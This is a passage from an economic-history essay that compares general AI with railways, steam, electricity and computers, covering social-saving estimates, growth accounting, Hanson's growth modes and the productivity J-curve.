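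Local transport was harder to value because many farms were viable only with a railway nearby. Hauling their crops by wagon would sometimes have cost many times what the crops were worth, and a railway cannot be worth more to a farm than everything the farm produces. Fogel therefore made two estimates. The first, alpha, assumed that without railways people would have sent the same goods between the same places, which makes it an upper limit. The second, beta, allowed for people adapting. Farming would have been viable up to about forty miles from navigable water, and National Review reports that this zone held 76% of the farmland in use in 1890. Fogel also used detailed maps to find routes for 37 more canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that would have covered their costs. Better roads would have helped too, and some remote farms would have closed. With these adjustments, the saving on local farm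 transport fell as low as 0.8% of gross national product (GNP).

Fogel used the alpha method and a rough extrapolation to other goods to conclude that railways saved at most 4.7% of GNP on freight in 1890. This is a large figure for one technology, about thirty times the 0.15% of GDP that superconductors might save in electricity. But the American economy was growing by roughly 4% a year at the time, so by this estimate it would have reached the same output without railways a little over a year later.

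Some critics thought the figure was too high. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton pointed out that people would have shipped less at the higher price. In 1979 Fogel accepted the point and calculated that allowing for a realistic response to prices would cut his estimate of the agricultural saving by 28%. The correction strengthened his main argument that the economy could have managed without railways, since even the overestimate was below 5%.

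Paul David thought the figure was far too low. Cheap transport lets firms sell to a wider market, and in some industries larger firms have lower costs. David did not estimate these benefits, but suggested they could be ten times the social saving, which would make railways worth nearly half of GNP. He gave no examples of such industries. Leunig offers the retailer Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products. Canals would not have served that business well. Nicholas Crafts and Abay Mulatu later measured a related benefit, the gain from firms being able to locate near one another. They found it was small for Britain in 1911 because canals had already made much of it possible.

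Other objections could push the figure either way. Fogel assumed that canals could have carried far more traffic at the same cost per ton, but extra traffic might have caused congestion or justified bigger and cheaper boats. Albert Fishlow, making different but equally defensible assumptions, put the saving in 1890 at about twice Fogel's figure. So the direct saving was probably no more than 10% of GNP, well short of the third of national income that a comparison with wagons alone would suggest. The benefits that David described would add an unknown amount.

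Fishlow found that the trunk lines, which were the busiest, accounted for only 8% of the total saving because they followed routes that already had good canals. Lines that replaced wagons saved much more. The same pattern appears to some extent between countries. Estimated savings on freight were about 4% of national income in Britain in 1865, but about 20 to 40% in Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals. Russia and Colombia are exceptions, at under 5%, possibly because they built too few lines or already had good rivers.

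### What steam added to British growth

Railways were one of three main uses of steam, along with steamships and the stationary engines that drove pumps and machinery. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated what all three added to the growth of output per worker in Britain between 1760 and 1910. For each use there are two parts to add together:

contribution = (share of national income earned by steam equipment × growth in steam equipment per worker) + gain from better and cheaper steam technology

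Stationary steam engines between 1870 and 1910 illustrate the calculation. Income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so the increase in horsepower per worker contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period, this saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

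| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | None | None | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | None | Negligible | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

*Percentage points added to the yearly growth of British output per worker.*

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth in output per worker during the Industrial Revolution as historians usually date it, from about 1760 to 1830. Its contribution was largest between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and even then it accounted for little more than a third of the growth. Over the full 150 years, the contributions in the table add up to a rise of about 29% in output per worker. Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output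 per worker grew to roughly 2.8 times its 1760 level, so steam accounts for about a quarter of the growth.

These figures leave out most of steam's indirect benefits, which probably matters little for the period before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had helped Birmingham and Manchester grow into industrial centres. After 1850 the indirect benefits may have been much larger. The Corliss engine, which British firms first installed in 1861, ran more smoothly, used less fuel, and helped factories grow and cluster together. Including such effects would raise the estimate of steam's contribution and place more of it after 1850.

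### Why steam took so long

Early steam engines were expensive to run. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and Watt's still burned 12.5. Water wheels remained cheaper for many mills, and steam did not catch up with water power until 1830, when Britain had about 165,000 horsepower of each. By then steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. In a typical Lancashire mill, a year's steam power cost just over £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. This had fallen to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

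Most of that later fall came from steam at higher pressure, which needs much less coal. Engineers in Cornwall were using it early in the nineteenth century, because coal was very expensive there and the tin mines needed pumping. The Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed a reliable engine more than an economical one, so high pressure made sense for them only after a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure worked so well until around 1850, and engineers then put far more effort into it.

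On ships, coal also took up space needed for cargo. A steamship crossed the Atlantic under continuous power in 1838, but as late as 1870 a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was unprofitable. More efficient engines and cheap steel hulls brought the Far East and California within reach of British steamships by the 1890s.

Steam also reached only part of the economy. In 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services apart from transport used hardly any. By the share rule, this limited use kept steam's contribution to national growth small. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, roughly twice the delay for electricity.

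AI's effects might arrive with less delay than steam's because AI is starting in a larger part of the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, note that steam engine production reached 4% of GDP only in the 1860s, whereas software has already reached about 4% in some countries. All business investment in knowledge, including research, design and marketing, is 10 to 15%. This is a fair reason to expect AI's effects sooner, but steam's share was small partly because of its early weaknesses, since mill owners did not buy engines that cost more than water power. A large software industry will not speed up AI's effects much in jobs that AI cannot yet do cheaply and reliably.

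### Living standards before and after

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), the source of the six measures mentioned earlier, shows that the Industrial Revolution's effects were large, which makes steam's modest figures more puzzling.

| Measure | Before about 1800 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, world average | About 25 to 30 years | About 66 years |
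| GDP per person, world average, in 1990 dollars | About 90 to 200 | About 6,500 |
| People in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A minority |
| Energy used per person, in the leading regions of East and West | Slow growth over millennia | Many times higher |
| War-making capacity, in the same regions | Small changes by modern standards | Vastly greater |
| People living in democracies | Very few | A large share |

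War-making capacity is a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in a few hours can also fly people and goods. Historians also have unusually good records of weapons and fortifications.

World life expectancy may have varied by about five years between 1000 BCE and 1760, and it then rose by about 36 years. The companion post, *Three wild speculations*, summarizes the findings: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened."

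Most of the improvement in living standards came after the classic revolution was over. Muehlhauser uses estimates that put world GDP per person at $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. According to research that Kishtainy cites, British workers' real wages stagnated in the early decades even as output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Many hand-loom weavers in Manchester worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay as machines took over their trade. The Economic History Society's *British wellbeing 1780-1850* reports that declining health halted the improvement in overall wellbeing in the 1840s. Steam and living standards both made their largest gains late, which resolves part of the puzzle. But steam contributed a quarter of British growth, which still cannot explain a thirtyfold rise in world income.

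Long-run data on happiness, friendship and community do not exist, and Muehlhauser is unsure whether happiness rose as much as income and health. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused most of the change, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong". Medicine, public health and political reform also played a part, and historians disagree about how much industry contributed to each.

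In the same work, Muehlhauser uses this scale to compare possible future developments, and expects even a universal cure for cancer to have a vastly smaller impact than AI that automates most human labour. It is easy to believe that the cure would rank low, since adding a few years to life expectancy is a small change next to adding 36 years. AI's place on the scale depends on whether automation would change health, wealth and freedom in ways like those in the table, which the history of the Industrial Revolution cannot settle.

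### Three modes of growth

The table compares levels before and after, whereas the economist Robin Hanson studied how fast the world economy grew and found that its growth rate had changed very few times. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three periods of steady growth to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. Output doubles at regular intervals within each period, and the intervals are far shorter in each successive period. A later popular account, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives rounded figures for the same three periods.

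| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 230,000 years | Not applicable |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

Hanson's preferred version of the model lets an old mode and a new one overlap. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, total output is:

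(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson's estimate is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. One explanation is that foragers and farmers competed for the same land, so farming pushed foraging out, whereas industry's machines raised harvests and better harvests freed workers for factories.

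This version implies that the industrial mode's true doubling time is 6.3 years and that the world has been approaching it slowly, with the new mode overtaking the old in about 2020. So far that looks wrong. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Of the earlier doublings listed in the post *Hyperbolic growth*, the shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975. The table therefore uses 15 years, which is close to the fastest doubling the world economy has achieved.

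According to Hanson, most great inventions do not change the growth rate. Fire, writing, computers and plastics each arrived during an existing growth mode and did not start a new one, and no single technology visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003. Inventors continually improve thousands of things, each a small part of the economy, and steady growth is the sum of these improvements. By this standard, a room-temperature superconductor would almost certainly be like plastics, contributing to growth without changing its usual rate.

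### The agricultural revolution

Farming sped up growth more than industry did. The world had perhaps 4 million people when farming began about 10,000 years ago. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, compared with every 250,000 years for foragers. Farming has a good claim to rank above industry, whether judged by the number of lives it supports or by its long-run effect on civilisation, since cities and factories could not have existed without it.

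The agricultural revolution ranks far lower when judged by wellbeing. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, and that more people came to live under strict hierarchies and in slavery. The extra food led to a larger population rather than a better-fed one, which kept incomes near subsistence for thousands of years. Industrial output grew faster than population, so the average person eventually became richer. Ranking general AI with both the agricultural and industrial revolutions therefore implies an enormous rise in output but leaves open whether ordinary people would be better off.

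### What another shift would mean

If a new growth mode were 60 to 250 times faster than the industrial one, in line with earlier transitions, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three months and about three weeks. The world economy would then grow 16-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 100,000-fold at the faster one.

IEEE Spectrum gives an even shorter range, from a week to a month. This does not follow from its own figures of a 15-year doubling time and a 60- to 250-fold speedup, but it roughly fits Hanson's preferred model, in which a 6.3-year doubling time would fall to between nine days and a little over five weeks. The original paper estimates 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Growth has not reached the 6.3-year pace, so the slower range is the better reading of the pattern.

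Either range goes far beyond what economists usually mean by explosive growth. If world output grew by 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years, less than six times as fast as the 15-year doublings of the industrial era. A person could therefore expect general AI to cause explosive growth but a much smaller acceleration than either of the earlier two. Evidence that 30% growth is possible would not show that the economy could double in three weeks, which is less time than it takes to build a factory or grow a crop.

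Hanson also asked which inventions could cause a shift of this size, using reasoning close to the share rule. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small part of a rich economy. Even machines that could build things atom by atom would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing is less than a tenth of American GDP. Wages, by contrast, account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most mental work. Economists have since studied this prospect with models of growth under full automation.

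The pattern is a poor guide to when the next shift will come. Output doubled about nine times in the foraging era and seven in the farming era, and has already doubled about ten times in the industrial era. The next shift would be overdue if every era lasted a similar number of doublings, but nothing in economic theory requires eras to be that regular. Hanson wrote in a later abstract that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

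### How far to trust the ancient figures

Bradford DeLong, whose series Hanson used, had no records of the world economy's output in 5000 BCE, so he estimated it from population, assuming a simple relationship between population growth and output per person. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he accepts that measuring early production takes "truly heroic assumptions". The population figures are also guesses. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced one widely used set, covering 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Estimates for later centuries are not much more reliable. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don’t Know How Good We Have It* points out that they may rest on four or five surviving data points for every few centuries.

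The foraging figure is especially weak. It is based on the population growing from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, which takes between eight and nine doublings. If the starting population was 100,000, it doubled only about five times, or once every 375,000 years or so, and growth under farming was more than 400 times as fast as under foraging, instead of 250. The calculation also assumes steady growth. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suggests that human evolution and changes in climate probably explain most of the variation in population before farming, in which case there may have been no steady foraging rate to measure.

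With data this poor, very different models can fit. Roodman describes the last 12,000 years with one continuously accelerating curve, without separate modes:

growth rate = s × (world output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is steady. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The reasoning is that a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still. On a graph of this curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle bends.

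If the curve continued, output would become infinite, in 2047 by Roodman's median estimate. Roodman notes that this is physically impossible, and growth has slowed since the 1970s. He concludes more cautiously that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be less secure than it looks, and that the economy could speed up greatly or collapse. The curve also underpredicts the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

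*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) gives a third description, of productivity rather than total output. It finds that productivity grows by fixed amounts, as in 100, 102, 104, and that the amount itself has increased only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Most economists instead assume that productivity grows by a fixed percentage, which makes each year's gain larger than the last. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that the additive model also forecasts better than the usual one. If these papers are right, the growth rate tends to fall between those increases, and the Industrial Revolution began one of several periods of growth rather than a single permanent one.

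None of these objections refutes the increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel considers it secure and disputes only whether it continued a much older acceleration. The evidence that growth sped up with farming is weaker, but it does not depend entirely on the world totals. Archaeologists can estimate how many people lived in a region by radiocarbon dating their remains, and Roodman notes that these estimates suggest populations in several regions grew faster after they took up farming.

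Hanson's exact ratios are unreliable, and so is a forecast of three-week doublings that relies on them. Two past shifts would be a small sample even with perfect data, and the larger ratio depends on a guess about foragers. The evidence still supports a weaker conclusion, that the world's growth rate has at least once risen to many times its earlier level. Roodman adds that if growth did accelerate in separate episodes, another episode would be no less likely. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still thinks a long acceleration is a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the data. The history shows that a new jump in growth is possible, but gives no reliable estimate of its size or date.

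### A technology and a transition

Steam was only one of the many technologies of the Industrial Revolution, which largely explains why Crafts finds that its contribution was modest while Muehlhauser's table shows enormous change. Crafts isolates the effect of steam, whereas the table measures everything that changed over two centuries.

The change in energy involved more than the steam engine. Earlier economies drew most of their energy from plants, which fed people and animals and supplied firewood, according to a VoxEU article on the Industrial Revolution as an energy revolution. Adam Smith and David Ricardo both expected this dependence on land to limit living standards, and Ricardo thought the limit would be permanent. Coal removed it, and the British had burned coal to heat their homes and to make bricks, glass and iron before many of them used it to drive machinery. The change in how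 people invented things may have mattered more than the change in energy. Crafts called the invention of a method of invention the essence of the Industrial Revolution, but Bontadini and colleagues class steam as a general-purpose technology and not as an invention of that kind.

Saying that general AI will matter as much as steam is a much weaker claim than saying it will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. AI would match steam if it added about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth at its peak, which economists could test with the share rule. Some forecasts are already higher. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as one percentage point a year in the United States, more than double steam's contribution in its best period in Britain. If output per worker would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the extra point would cut its doubling time from 35 years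 to about 23. That would make AI a very successful technology, but its effect would still be much smaller than that of farming, which shortened doubling times from millennia to centuries, or industry, which shortened them from centuries to decades.

The claim that general AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution needs more support than a forecast of cost savings. It requires growth to stay faster for generations, or living standards to change on the scale shown in Muehlhauser's table. During the Industrial Revolution, such changes took coal, railways, electricity, modern medicine and much else. A new transition might need robots, far more energy and new institutions, and each of these could be slow to build even if the AI systems were excellent.

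People on both sides of the debate move between the two claims too easily. Crafts's figures cast doubt on whether steam caused the Industrial Revolution, which weakens a possible argument that AI will cause another because it is also a general-purpose technology. A sceptic might conclude that AI will not change the world because steam added less than half a percentage point a year, but the world changed while steam was adding that little. The figure is evidence about one machine and doesn't show how large the next transition could be.

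General AI could still justify the larger claim if, unlike steam, it supplied many of the other parts of the transition itself. A steam engine could not design a loom or work out how to smelt iron with coal, but general AI could take on tasks of that kind in every industry. If robots and cheap energy were arriving anyway, it might still end up like steam, accounting for perhaps a quarter of the growth. Its share would be much larger if research by AI systems brought them decades earlier.

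## Electricity and computers

People most often compare AI with electricity and computers. Both spread to most of the economy but took decades to raise productivity noticeably. In 1989, economists were puzzled that computers were doing so little for productivity. That year, the economic historian Paul David pointed out in *Computer and Dynamo* (a dynamo is an electric generator) that electricity had also done little for about forty years, until manufacturers redesigned their factories around it.

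### How factories changed over to electricity

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes American factories before electric motors arrived in the 1880s. A water wheel or steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

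At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than a thousand looms. Electricity brought power from distant rivers, but it did not change how anyone worked inside the mill.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This let them switch off any group they were not using, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so by the share rule the saving was at most 0.25 × 3%, or 0.75% of costs.

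Much larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as a shared motor, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. It also usually cost more to install. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled. Workshops became brighter and cleaner, and machines ran at steadier speeds.

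*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that unit drive also allowed lighter, cheaper factories, because walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafts. Manufacturers increasingly built factories on a single storey, with materials moving in a line from one machine to the next.

In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Many said they got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied most of these reports, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But even a 20% gain is more than 25 times the largest likely saving on fuel. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

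An economist in 1900 who applied the share rule to electric motors as a cheaper source of power would therefore have missed most of their value. Simple estimates for AI could be too low for the same reason.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (Devine and David, 2000) gives the share of power for American factory machinery that came from electric motors.

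| Year | Electric share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Manufacturers had several reasons to wait. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and electricity from utilities did not become cheap until about 1914 to 1917. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for almost two-thirds of their motor capacity. David and Wright argue that the main reason was that the old factories still worked, and scrapping them early was rarely profitable. High investment in the 1920s gave firms the opportunity to build new ones.

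Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital, which includes buildings and machines, halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half over the next ten years.

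Productivity in the whole private economy rose by about 22% in the 1920s, or 2% a year. *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) cites an estimate by the economic historian Alexander Field that manufacturing accounted for more than 80% of that growth, which would be about 1.6 percentage points a year. If electricity was responsible for half of manufacturing's contribution, it added 0.8 points a year, roughly twice what steam added in its best period in Britain. This comparison is rough, because electricity's half share is an assumption and the steam estimate also counts growth in the number of engines.

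Changes in the labour market also helped. More than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but war and then legislation ended this mass immigration. By the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to the combination of electricity with these changes. Ford was also unusually open about how its assembly line worked, so other firms could copy it.

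Electric motors made a surge in productivity possible, but evidence from other countries suggests that whether a country had one depended on its workforce, investment and power supply. According to David and Wright, productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it doubled to 4.3% in the 1920s before falling back. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power when they compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

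### Cheap computation and Solow's paradox

The price of computation has fallen further than the price of almost anything else people buy. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that by the mid-2000s computing was at least a trillion times cheaper than calculation by hand. David estimates that the price of a given amount of computing performance fell about 20% a year in the 1990s, a rate that cuts it by almost 90% in a decade.

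Economic growth showed little sign of this. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox, or the productivity paradox. According to the figures available to David, American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, compared with about 3.1% between 1950 and 1972.

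David describes three common explanations: official statistics were missing much of the benefit, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the benefits were real but would take a long time to arrive. He favoured the third, although he thought poor measurement was part of the problem. For instance, airlines' 24-hour telephone booking was clearly better for customers, but the output figures did not capture the improvement.

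Growth accounting explains much of the disappointment without any error in the statistics. Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Their contribution to growth was therefore:

(0.009 × 17) + (0.007 × 15) ≈ 0.26 percentage points a year

Like early steam, the technology was too small a part of the economy to add much. David accepted the calculation but pointed out that it did not explain why overall productivity growth had collapsed.

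Firms also found personal computers hard to use well. In the 1970s some had bought machines built for a single task, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but someone had to adapt the computers to each job. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including training, support and maintenance. David argues that people used the computers to produce better-looking documents and more reports, while the organisation of work changed little.

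The productivity surge finally came in the mid-1990s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an article for the Economic Innovation Group, puts growth in American output per hour at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then fell to about 1.5% in the 2010s, even though computers kept improving and smartphones spread. Nine years at the faster rate left output per hour about 14% higher than nine years at the slower rate would have. This looks more like a rise in the level of output, as Baily and colleagues describe for the light bulb, than a permanent increase in growth.

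Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. If general AI matched electricity or computers by this measure, it would therefore leave output per hour perhaps 10 to 35% higher than otherwise. This measure leaves out much of what electricity did outside factories, including lighting homes and making computers possible.

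### The productivity J-curve

Slow growth early in a technology's life seems to be common. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971. They find that American productivity growth tended to be lower in these two eras than at other times. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of this slowness with the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first dips below true productivity and later rises above it.

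The cause is investment that accountants do not record as investment. If a firm pays its staff to put up an office building, the building counts as output. If it pays them to retrain colleagues or reorganize its work, the wages count as a cost, but the result does not count as output, even though it will be useful for years. Productivity then looks lower than it is. Later, the new skills and methods help produce goods, but statisticians do not count them among the inputs, so productivity looks higher than it is.

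Suppose a firm uses $100 million of labour and equipment a year to make $100 million of goods. For five years it moves a tenth of these resources from production to reorganising itself around a new technology. In each of those years it makes $90 million of goods and creates $10 million of new methods and skills, which become useful once the reorganisation is finished. It then returns all its resources to production and makes $115 million of goods a year. The methods and skills cost $50 million in total, so at a return of 10% they count as a further input of $5 million a year.

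| Stage | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1.00 |
| Reorganising | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 | (90 + 10) ÷ 100 = 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 115 ÷ 100 = 1.15 | 115 ÷ (100 + 5) ≈ 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls 10% and then rises 28%, while true productivity never falls and rises by about 10%. Customers do get fewer goods for five years, so the dip is not only an accounting error. Syverson reports that, for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10%.

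Because of the J-curve, growth statistics can look equally weak for years whether a new technology will eventually be very valuable or firms are wasting money on it. Economists have therefore looked for other signs of the hidden investment. David cites research by Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang, who found that investors valued firms with many computers far above the worth of their physical assets, as they might if those firms had built up valuable methods and skills. But some of that research dates from the stock-market boom of the late 1990s, when investors overvalued many technology companies.

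### Whether the delays are getting shorter

The delay between a technology's arrival and its main effect on productivity seems to have shortened, but the estimate for computers depends heavily on which date is used for their arrival.

| Technology | Starting point | Main effect on productivity | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 80 years |
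| Electricity, in the United States | Edison's first power stations, 1881 | 1919–1929 | 40 years |
| Computers, in the United States | Microprocessor, 1971 | 1995–2004 | 25 years |
| Computers, counted from an earlier start | First commercial computers, early 1950s | 1995–2004 | 45 years |

The delay fell again with computers if measured from the microprocessor, but not if measured from the first commercial computers. The microprocessor is arguably the fairer starting point, because the delay for electricity is measured from Edison's power stations, which came decades after the first electric motors.

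David also compared how fast the two technologies spread. Electric motors took about 25 years to go from 0.5% to 38% of factory power. Computers' share of the services that businesses get from their equipment made the same rise in about 18 years. But David thought this comparison exaggerated the difference, because the figures for computers allow for improvements in quality and those for motors do not. He preferred to use the motors that drove machines on the factory floor. Their share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, nearly the same as the 26.4% a year for computers' share between 1979 and 1997.

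Despite this close match, David and Wright warn against using one technology to predict the other, because similar numbers can easily arise by coincidence. They think the history of electricity showed only that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, not that a surge had to follow.

Countries that start adopting a technology later can also adopt it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan finished electrifying its factories even earlier, using technology from abroad. Kishtainy thinks AI may affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, based on the experience of computers. This is reasonable, but three technologies are too few to establish a trend.

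### Doubts about the category

Comparisons of this kind assume that general-purpose technologies are similar enough for one to be a guide to another. Some economists doubt that the category is sound, and one way to test it is with patents. If electricity was unusually general, inventors in many fields should have built on electrical inventions. A common measure is:

generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

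Each s is the share of a patent's later citations that comes from one field. The score is 0 if all the citations come from a single field and 0.75 if they come equally from four fields.

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, used citation-based measures to study patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. Electrical inventions were no more general than others of the time by these measures, so Moser and Nicholas rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Computers did better in a similar test by Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), described in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*. They searched three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999, and the most general ones they found were mostly in computing and communications.

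Petralia replies that citations are a poor way to study old inventions. Digital patent records begin in 1975, so an electrical patent from the 1920s may score well only if inventors were still citing it half a century later. Petralia instead looked at what patents contained when they were new. The electrical share of American patents rose from about 1% in 1850 to almost 10% in 1930, and by these measures electricity met all the criteria for a general-purpose technology. Its spread was also associated with higher incomes and wages in American counties, after allowing for factors such as mineral deposits.

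The county results are the more persuasive part of this reply. Petralia began from the view that a test electricity fails might be a bad test, and passing a new test designed with electricity in mind is weaker evidence. Still, Moser and Nicholas's sample came from a decade when electricity was already mature, and the most general electrical inventions may have been older.

Field objects to the concept of a general purpose technology. He points out that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, had only one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but is only slightly better than other pens (quoted in Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*). If generality does not predict importance, it is unclear what the category explains.

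Bekar and colleagues answer that nobody claimed only general-purpose technologies could be important. They exclude the felt-tipped pen because a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes. They accept that the boundary is vague, but so is the one between a monopoly and an industry with a few large firms, and economists find that distinction useful.

Their own list of examples includes railways, which is a difficulty because Fogel showed that canals were a fairly close substitute for railways for much American freight. Steam was also a close substitute for electricity as long as manufacturers only wanted to turn shafts. Whether a technology has substitutes depends on the use and the date, so it is hard to classify a new one such as AI in advance.

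Even supporters worry about how many technologies now qualify. David and Wright note that published lists include lasers, the internet and the factory system, and comment that "history may not have been long enough" for so many separate revolutions.

Bekar and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose technology need not cause a slowdown followed by a surge. Only some early theories predicted that pattern, so finding no surge, as Ristuccia and Solomou did, does not disprove the concept. This argument defends the concept well but makes it much less useful for forecasting.

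### Whether general AI would face the same delay

DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM stands for modern advanced machine-learning models), expects AI to repeat the history of the dynamo. He argues that firms have enough good software but too few managers willing to abandon old ways of working, and cites a finding that only 1% of firms consider their use of AI mature. Syverson likewise says that companies must train workers and redesign their procedures before they can benefit from AI.

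Both describe a tool that people have to fit into a firm. General AI could do nearly all the cognitive work of the managers, engineers and programmers who fit it in, including writing the specialised software a firm needs. Most of the hidden investment behind the J-curve is work of this kind. If general AI cut the cost of the reorganisation in the earlier example from $10 million a year for five years to $2 million in one year, measured productivity would dip by 2% for one year instead of 10% for five.

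DeLong also doubts that faster work always saves time. If everyone writes three times as fast, everyone has three times as much to read. For someone who spends a share w of the working day writing and the rest reading, the same day's work now takes:

w ÷ 3 + 3 × (1 − w)

This is less than a full day only if w is more than three-quarters. General AI could avoid the problem by also doing the reading, but only if people let it act on what it reads without checking everything themselves. David's list of what a new technology needs includes new laws, regulations and habits of mind. AI could draft a regulation in minutes, but people would still have to agree to it.

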